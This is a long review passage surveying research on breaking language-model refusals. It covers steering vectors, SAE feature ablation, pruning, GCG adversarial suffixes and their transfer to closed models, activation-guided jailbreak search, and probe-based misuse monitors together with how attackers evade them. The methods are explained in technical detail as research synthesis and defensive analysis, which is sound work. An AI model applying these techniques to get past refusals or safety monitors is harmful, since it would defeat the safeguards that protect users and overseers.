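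Wang and Shu measured refusals crudely, by looking for stock phrases. By this measure, the unmodified Llama 2 refused only three-quarters of plainly harmful requests, although the same model complied with none of the HarmBench requests that Arditi and colleagues gave it. Some answers were also of little use, such as a poor attempt at a spam-sending program.

By 2025, researchers were using the same idea to audit models. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) steered eight open-weight models with two methods. Universal Steering learns a direction from labelled examples, while Representation Engineering takes the main direction in which contrasting pairs of prompts differ. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each steered model complied with, as judged by Grok-4, another language model.

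| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 91 | 83 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 | 59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57 | 82 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1 | 67 |
| Phi-4 14B | 55 | 0 |

A low rate with one method is weak evidence that a model is safe. An auditor using only Representation Engineering would have judged Phi-4 14B robust and Phi-4 3.8B weak, while one using only Universal Steering would have concluded the opposite. The evidence that GPT-oss-120B is robust is stronger because both methods failed on it. As the steering strength increased, the model went from refusing to producing gibberish, and no strength tested in between made it mostly comply. But a different steering direction might work, and the smaller GPT-oss model had the highest rate in the table.

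The high rates also warrant caution. Grok-4 classified one answer about counterfeiting money as compliance, although the answer's advice amounted to using a fake bill.

Steering also works on masked diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens rather than writing one token after another. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering one such model, LLaDA, cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from about 98% to between 0% and 16%.

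### Switching off sparse features

A steering vector combines everything that distinguishes two sets of examples. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the separate features that a model needs in order to refuse. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active with strength zᵢ, switching off a set S of features gives

x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in S

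This subtracts only what the autoencoder attributes to those features on that prompt. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

For each of 861 harmful prompts, Prakash and colleagues took the features closest to the model's refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as refusals usually do. Switching off the remaining features turned refusal into compliance on 70% of the prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen active features, which produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma.

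The features are hard to interpret because they controlled refusal without clearly representing anything related to it. The search found 110 in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Some concerned harm or violence, but most seemed to be about programming or punctuation. Three people read descriptions of Llama features and assigned them to categories of harm. Their labels matched the categories on which the features were active only 13.4% of the time.

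Many of the features were also inactive on the prompts where the model seemed to need them. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features alone and switched off only the active ones, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Switching off the active features had evidently caused some of the inactive ones to turn on and restore the refusal. Someone who switches off only the features that are active at first will therefore miss these backups.

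This method gives an attacker little advantage over abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction in a single edit. It starts from that same direction but then searches for features prompt by prompt. It is more useful to researchers who want to know what refusal consists of.

### Harm from vectors that nobody meant as attacks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether steering weakens safety even when nobody intends it to. They added vectors with random directions, which represent nothing in particular, to models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from families including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. They tried each vector on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a second language model judged the answers, counting incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

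*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering along random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. (The first version reported higher rates, from 2% to 27%.) The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B along 1,000 SAE features, most of them unrelated to safety. The conference abstract describes these features as comparable to random directions in their potential for harm, while the paper's conclusion reports compliance 1 to 4 percentage points higher for the features. So the problem is probably not specific to SAE features, and a meaningful label on a vector doesn't make it safer to steer with than a random one.

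The features varied widely in their effect. Of the 1,000 tested, 817 broke the model's refusal of at least one of the 100 requests, 353 broke it for at least five, and the most harmful broke it for 35. The added vectors were large, comparable in length to the activations themselves, so weaker steering would probably break fewer refusals.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors that a developer might want to use. One made models more willing to answer, and another made them write in JSON, a format that other programs can read. They built both from harmless examples and applied them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Attackers could only send prompts and could not control the steering.

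As intended, the compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid output by 6 to 13 percentage points. But steering also made automated jailbreak searches much more successful, with success rates above 80% on HarmBench and close to 99% in some cases.

The compliance vector unsurprisingly weakened safety. Xiong and colleagues made it by contrasting refusals with compliant answers, so it is close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed. It would also have brought Llama 3 little benefit for the loss of safety, since the model refused only 2% of harmless requests to begin with. The JSON vector is a better test of accidental harm, because its examples concerned only the format of the answer.

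### Why unrelated vectors weaken refusal

The simplest explanation is that a vector meant for something else happens to point partly against refusal. If r is the refusal direction, with length one, steering changes an activation's component along r by a fixed amount:

r·x′ = r·x + a(r·v)

If v also has length one and its cosine similarity with r is −0.3, adding 10v lowers the refusal component by 3, regardless of what the developer intended v to do.

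*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreak prompts by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak prompt, and to 80% with one.

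A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect a model. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In all six models except the smallest, Qwen 3B, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected one type of jailbreak.

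The overlap with r accounts for only part of the effect. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along r before adding the vector to the model, the average effect on jailbreaks in those five models shrank by just 15% to 25%.

Both results make sense if refusal depends on several directions that steering vectors tend to affect together. Suppose five perpendicular directions contribute equally to refusal, and each trait vector pushes against all five to the same degree. The overlap with any one of them then predicts the total effect perfectly, but removing that overlap eliminates only a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, based on the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, and add that later layers may recreate the removed component.

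Overlap with the refusal direction r explains the effect of random vectors less well. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity with r of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful SAE features with r and found an average similarity of 0.027, close to the value expected by chance. They concluded that these features disrupt refusal in a more complicated, nonlinear way.

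Another of their experiments suggests that successful random vectors have something in common. They averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same harmful request. The averages made models comply with other harmful requests about four times as often as random vectors did. In Falcon 3 7B, averaging raised the compliance rate from 5.7% to 63.4%, but it did not raise it in Qwen 2.5 32B.

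If the 20 vectors had nothing in common, their average would be another random vector. Suppose instead that each has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with some shared direction and is otherwise random. Averaging shrinks the random parts by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the average has a similarity of about 0.13 with the shared direction. A component too small to notice in any single vector can therefore become important in the average. The shared direction could be the refusal direction r or something else, and comparing individual features with r can't show which.

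Xiong and colleagues found that steering made the activations for harmful requests look more like those for harmless ones, and that it changed the model's word choices most in the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training strongly affects how an answer begins, and a model that has started to comply tends to continue. This could explain how a vector for JSON affects refusal, since a model steered to open with a bracket is less likely to open with a refusal.

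### How localised safety training is

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of a model that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights fit this description, as did about 2.5% of the ranks, the independent directions that make up each weight matrix. Removing either set weakened safety and left most other abilities intact.

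In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) targeted something even smaller, a single attention head, which is a component that moves information between token positions. Disabling one head made Llama 2 7B answer 16 times as many harmful requests, although this changed only 0.006% of the model's parameters.

These results support the view that safety training is shallow, meaning that it adds a small control to a model whose harmful abilities remain. They don't show that the whole refusal mechanism is in one place, because disabling one part can stop a mechanism that depends on many. Wei and colleagues also found that a small amount of retraining could still undo a model's safety even when they limited how much the parts they had identified could change. A developer therefore can't protect refusal just by locking those parts. The backup features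 in Llama and Gemma also suggest that refusal is more spread out than the smallest successful edit implies.

Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *REPIT*, showed that refusal can also be removed for narrow topics only, which broad safety tests may miss.

### Steering as a product

Companies that offer steering as a service let customers change a model's activations without giving them its weights. Korznikov and colleagues tested a public service from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for "brand identity", a concept a marketing department might reasonably want to strengthen. With the service's default settings, the model complied with several harmful requests, often after a disclaimer or under the pretence of writing fiction. They chose this feature because it had been unusually effective in their earlier tests, so the example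 shows that steering can have this effect but not how often it does.

The averaging attack is a greater concern for such a service, because an attacker only needs to steer the model and read its answers. A company that keeps its weights secret but lets customers add arbitrary vectors gives up part of the protection that secrecy provides. Limiting customers to a fixed set of features would prevent them from adding random vectors, but some of those features could still be unsafe.

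Testing all the features offered to customers in advance is difficult. Checking 1,000 features against 100 harmful requests takes 100,000 answers at a single steering strength, and customers who can combine two features have 499,500 pairs to choose from. Testing with a small sample of requests could miss harmful features, because those that broke refusals in one category of harm seldom worked in another. Blocking features with suspicious names would also have missed the "brand identity" feature, which broke refusals despite its harmless name.

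Checking the finished answers is more practical, because an output filter can be used without identifying the vector that caused the problem. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) recommends safeguards of this kind and warns that reversing a vector built to improve safety may make a model less safe. The filter has to check the whole answer, because a steered model may begin with a warning and then provide the harmful content.

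A company that chooses all the vectors itself has far fewer combinations to test. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the company should test the steered model as well as the original, including against attackers who revise their prompts after each refusal. Subtracting the refusal component from each vector, as Li and colleagues did, would help a little.

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attack on the datasets that users share to build steering vectors. By replacing 4% to 6% of the tokens in a dataset, an attacker can make the resulting vector point against the model's refusal direction while it still works as advertised on ordinary prompts.

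Even an accurate description of where a steering vector came from may not reveal what it does. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen 3.5 27B to write insecure code. They averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same programming prompts, and used the result as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model's activations led it to give harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, including disinformation and bad financial advice. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the retrained copy, and fewer of those answers contained stray code that might have alerted a reader.

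## Jailbreak prompts found with gradients and internal activations

Abliteration and steering require some control over a model's internals, but most users of a closed model can only send it text. Such an attacker can download an open-weight model, use its gradients or activations to find a prompt that makes it comply, and then try that prompt on the closed model.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

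The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like nonsense. The search tries to minimise

L = −log p(y | x, s)

where x is the request, s is the suffix and y is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request and restates it. The attacker doesn't need to supply a harmful answer, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The opening restates the request because otherwise the search might find a suffix that merely changes the subject, and the model would agree to tell a joke.

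Text is harder to optimise than an image. Someone altering an image can follow the gradient in small steps, making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, but a token can only be swapped for another whole token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token suffixes. Even changing just one token in a suffix gives 320,000 options, and testing each would take a separate run of the model.

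Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to narrow down the possible token replacements. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to that list estimates how much each replacement would change the loss. If the gradient is 0.2 for the current token, −1.5 for a second token and 0.9 for a third, switching to the second should change the loss by about −1.7, and switching to the third by about +0.7. These estimates are rough because replacing a token is a much larger change than the small ones a gradient describes, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process.

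Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that works on many requests by adding up the losses for several requests. The resulting suffix succeeded on 98% of requests not used in the search for Vicuna 7B and 84% for Llama 2 7B. AutoPrompt, an older method that chooses which position to change before it looks for a replacement, reached 98% on Vicuna and 35% on Llama 2.

### Transfer to closed models

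Zou and colleagues also ran the search on several open Vicuna and Guanaco models at once. They added the resulting suffixes to 388 harmful requests, which they sent to closed models. They shared preliminary results with the developers before publishing. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Request alone | Request plus an instruction to open with agreement | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
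|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been unusually easy targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that running the search for too long could reduce transfer, as the suffix became fitted to the models used in the search.

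Later work found transfer much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. On average, the suffixes did not increase harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction. Even suffixes found on Llama 2 13B itself raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Models fine-tuned only on example conversations were much easier to break than those trained on human preferences.

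Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had since blocked the attack. Their results show that an attacker can't rely on a suffix found on one model to work on another, though they don't contradict the 2023 figures.

### What a suffix does inside the model

GCG finds adversarial suffixes but doesn't show why they work. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. Activations along the refusal direction stayed high when they added a random suffix of the same length, but with the adversarial suffix they were similar to those for harmless requests.

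They traced the change to the model's attention heads. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they attended mainly to the suffix and contributed much less to that direction.

Arditi and colleagues note that separate work by Zou and others in 2023 found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harm. Both findings could be right, because Zhao and colleagues later showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A suffix might therefore suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

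Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the attention effect on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, also noticed that suffixes optimised for one request can work on others.

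The attacks depend on the suffix's influence on the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues prevented these tokens from attending to the suffix, almost every attack failed. For most suffixes, blocking this attention made the majority of attacks fail even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening for the model. So the suffixes do more than produce that opening, although the search optimized them only for that. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

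To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, they used the fact that an attention layer's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. If the suffix contributes c and the total is t, its share is

D = (c·t) / ‖t‖²

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (1, −3), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's share is 12/16 = 0.75, and the request's is 0.25. GCG suffixes had shares over 1.5 times as large as those of other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also tended to dominate most, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the relationship was strongest. The relationship held among prompts the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained.

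The refusal direction explains the success of adversarial suffixes better in some models than in others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tested each suffix on requests it wasn't made for. They measured how far each suffix pushes the activation back along the refusal direction r, and how far it shifts the activation perpendicular to r. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and a suffix moves the activation from (3, 5) to (3, 1), the component along r falls from 5.8 to 2.6, a push of 3.2. The perpendicular shift is 2.4.

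A larger push was associated with more successful transfer in all four models, but similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer between them. The push, the shift and how strongly the request itself activates the refusal direction together accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation in success on Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, but only 19% on Llama 3.2 1B, where suffixes transferred least.

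Some correlation with the push is unsurprising, since researchers choose the refusal direction for its influence on refusal. A stronger test is to search for suffixes that produce a larger push and see whether they work better.

### Replacing the target phrase with an internal target

An internal change that works on one model usually fails when an attacker copies it to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Take a network that computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w converts it into an output. A second network can use a matrix Q to rearrange these into Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw and still give the same output for every input, so any text that fools the first network also fools the second. But adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's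 by w·(Qδ), which can differ.

With w = (1, 0) and δ = (−1, 0), the first output falls by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ = (0, −1) and the second output doesn't change. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the typical effect is about 1.2% of the original and is equally likely to go in either direction. Gupta and colleagues also optimised vectors that replace words at the start of a prompt. These vectors jailbroke the language models they were made for but overwhelmingly failed on others, except where two models had closely aligned representations.

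A text attack found on one model may not work on another, because real models don't compute identical functions. But it can transfer, and text is the only input a closed model accepts, so several groups have used internal activations to guide the search for an ordinary text prompt.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, trained a linear probe to estimate the probability P that a model regards a request as malicious. They then searched for a prompt that minimises

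P(e′) × ‖e′ − e‖

where e is the activation for the original request and e′ is the activation after adding the prompt. The first factor rewards prompts that make the request look harmless, and the second penalises changes large enough to spoil the answer. Taken literally, the product is zero for a prompt that changes nothing, so the result must also depend on where the search starts and how it proceeds. The method used was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best prompts so far.

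The paper's most striking results come from editing Llama 2 7B's activations directly, which produced useful answers to 92% and 96% of the harmful requests in two test sets. These results don't measure what a prompt can achieve. Xu and colleagues are more cautious about prompts, writing that these "may be transferable to GPT-4".

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) keeps GCG's way of replacing tokens but drops the target phrase. Its search instead tries to move the activations into a region where the model doesn't refuse. The paper tests three definitions of that region, based on a probe, the refusal direction, and the attention of heads that matter for safety. The first two were nearly the same because the probe's weights pointed almost exactly along the refusal direction. Targeting the heads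 worked less well.

They report success rates of 80% to 95% within seconds or minutes on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, whereas GCG often took hours or failed. The search is faster partly because each step only has to run the model up to the last layer it targets.

A search aimed at an internal target can also hit that target without getting the attacker anything useful. Winninger and colleagues trained their probe on many requests about hacking and few about weapons. Some of the resulting prompts changed the probe's classification, but the models started discussing bombs and then wrote harmless Python code with a class named "Bomb".

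*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) also found a saving in time, on somewhat newer models. It used a probe to guide AutoDAN, a genetic search that normally aims for a target phrase. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion, the probe-guided search matched or beat the original in about half the time. Some of the prompts also transferred to other open models, though the probes that saved the most time didn't produce the prompts that transferred best.

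Other groups kept the target phrase and added a term based on internal activations to GCG's loss, which makes it easier to see what the activations contribute. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests for which a suffix jailbroke the model.

| Added term | Model | GCG alone | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the suffix | Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 |
| Attention to the suffix | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 |
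| Attention to the suffix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 |
| Push away from the refusal direction | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Shift perpendicular to the refusal direction | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The first three rows come from Ben-Tov and colleagues, whose added term required no extra computation. The last two come from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, who tried several strengths for the added term, and show the best result. At the highest strengths, the term made the attack worse than plain GCG.

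Winninger and colleagues also attacked Llama 3.2 1B by moving activations away from refusal, with a far higher success rate than Ball, Hasrati and colleagues. The results are compatible because Winninger's group optimised a prompt for each request, while Ball and Hasrati's group mostly measured how often a suffix worked on other requests. Targeting internal activations seems to make it much quicker to find a jailbreak for a given request, but helps less in finding a suffix that works on all requests.

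The attention results have another possible explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried starting GCG from hand-written jailbreaks, without changing what it optimised. In most cases, this improved the suffixes about as much as the attention term did. The hand-written text already drew a lot of attention, so the result fits their account of the mechanism. But an attacker could have got a similar benefit by copying a known jailbreak, with no knowledge of attention.

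### Comparing different kinds of jailbreak

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, an attacker could search for many kinds of prompt using one internal target. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, requests split into parts and GCG suffixes. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between activations for requests with and without the jailbreak.

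In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting the vector for one type while the model ran stopped many otherwise successful jailbreaks of other types, and worked much better than subtracting a random vector of the same length. The GCG vector had this effect too, although GCG suffixes look nothing like the other prompts.

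Effective jailbreaks also weakened the representation of a request's harmfulness in most of the models, but larger reductions didn't reliably go with more effective jailbreaks. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors barely reduced their similarity to one another, so they must have something else in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery checked the harmfulness direction only by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, so it may partly represent refusal.

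In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) represented the computation in Llama 2 7B as a graph of features. The weight of each connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the second feature with respect to the first. They compared the graphs for 30 pairs of clean and attacking prompts. Only one of four measures, how much the strongest paths through the graph changed, was clearly correlated with the attack's success (r = 0.46). Switching off the three most important features didn't stop any of the successful attacks.

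This is weak evidence about how jailbreaks work, because only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded. The clean prompts were also ordinary harmless questions, not the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. One pair, for example, matched a question about photosynthesis with an order to ignore all training, so the graphs differ in topic and harmfulness as well as in the jailbreak. Still, the failed interventions fit the earlier finding that models have backup features for refusal. Both suggest that a few features seldom control the outcome alone.

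In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B for small groups of sparse autoencoder features that lead to harmful answers. They started from the words in a prompt closest in meaning to the harmful content of an answer, found features active together on those words, and amplified them. Starting from a single word made answers more harmful about as often as starting from all the relevant words. The effect was much weaker on harmless versions of the same prompts, so most of these groups are specific to a prompt and would be poor targets for a general attack. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions can also break refusals, so a more harmful answer after amplification doesn't prove that the chosen features normally cause harmful answers.

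### Whether internal knowledge strengthens attacks on closed models

Knowledge of a model's internals clearly reduces the compute needed to attack small open models. There is some evidence that it also helps against closed models, but mostly older or smaller ones. *AttnGCG* (2024) added an attention target to GCG and reported better transfer to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro than plain GCG.

The most recent results come from Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*. In an open model, they identified a small set of "safety neurons" whose activity distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. They then had a diffusion language model write prompts, steering it towards wording that kept the activity of those neurons low. The search never queried the target model. The prompts succeeded 74.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 83.3% on Gemini 2.0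 Flash.

An earlier attack, NeuroStrike, had a success rate of 54.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. NeuroStrike also trains its prompts against safety neurons, so the improvement of almost 29 points is the difference between two ways of using internal knowledge, not a measure of that knowledge's value. Dumitrescu and colleagues' method needs far less computing because it doesn't train a separate model to write the prompts, and that may matter more to an attacker than the higher success rate.

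Both Gemini models are fast, low-cost versions from older generations. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026. For those models, knowledge of model internals so far mainly helps explain how jailbreaks might work, and nobody has shown that it makes jailbreaks more effective.

People can also achieve a lot without using gradients or internal activations. In the original GCG study, a researcher reworded the requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Simple changes, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

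Jailbreak prompts may also transfer less well to the best-protected models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B often worked on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak, but suffixes made for Qwen seldom worked on Llama. If this pattern holds more widely, an attacker who can only study a weakly protected open model will struggle to jailbreak a closed model with stronger safeguards, even if they understand the open model well.

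## Probes as monitors, and whether they should be kept secret

Researchers have used probes to search for jailbreak prompts. Developers use them to catch misuse while a model is still answering.

### From activations to an alarm

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds the probe's learned weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe becomes a monitor when a developer chooses a threshold and attaches an action to every probability above it, such as blocking the answer or sending the conversation for closer inspection.

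Suppose an activation has three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights (0.8, 0.4, 1.2) and a constant of −1. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.8. Adding the constant gives 0.8, and applying σ gives a probability of 0.69. This would trigger a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 but not one with a threshold of 0.9.

The probe gives each token in a conversation one such score, and a single token can score highly even in a harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore averages the scores of neighbouring tokens before applying σ. If four neighbouring tokens score −3, −3, 3 and −3, their average is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, whereas the third token alone would give 0.95.

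Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a monitor from sparse autoencoder features in a small Llama model. Their best rule caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones, while their strictest caught 92.8% and blocked 91.2%. Both rules block too many harmless prompts for a public service to use. Even with a much lower false alarm rate, most alarms can be false because harmful requests are rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 93 of them and flags 1% of the rest raises more than 100 false alarms for each correct one.

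### Why a probe costs so little

A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed to write its answer. The usual alternative, a second language model that reads the conversation, has to process every token from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a monitor would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

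A probe that needs few operations can still slow a model noticeably in practice. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. When the probe shared a GPU with the model and 64 people were using it, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but the service then needed five GPUs instead of four.

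### Probes in production

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and answers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In the newer system, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final decision combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe passed on. A probe used this way can be oversensitive because most of its false alarms only use a little computing time, and users never notice them.

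The drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the probe's contribution. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The clearer gain is in computing, since the system with the probe needs about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without one.

Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the new system and obtain answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so luck could explain part of the improvement.

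Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports test-set results, which may differ from the rates in production. The table compares the probe they selected with a monitor that uses a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
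| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini, although the margins of error were wide.

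Alfano and colleagues' probe seems to do even better compared with a language model. With both monitors set to flag about 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage is in locating the harm within a session. This matters to a developer who wants to stop one answer without ending the user's work. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56%.

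These developers all use probes alongside other safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal AI agents, with probes as "Layer 0". Above them are a model that reviews what the agents do, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff. Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

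### What publication gives away

Researchers have shown that attackers can evade activation monitors. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do little against attackers who adapt to a defence. How much publication helps such an attacker depends on what the developer publishes and whether the attacker has the monitored model's weights.

| What the developer publishes | Worth to someone without the weights | Worth to someone with the weights |
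|---|---|---|
| The idea | Almost nothing | Very little, since tools and instructions are already public |
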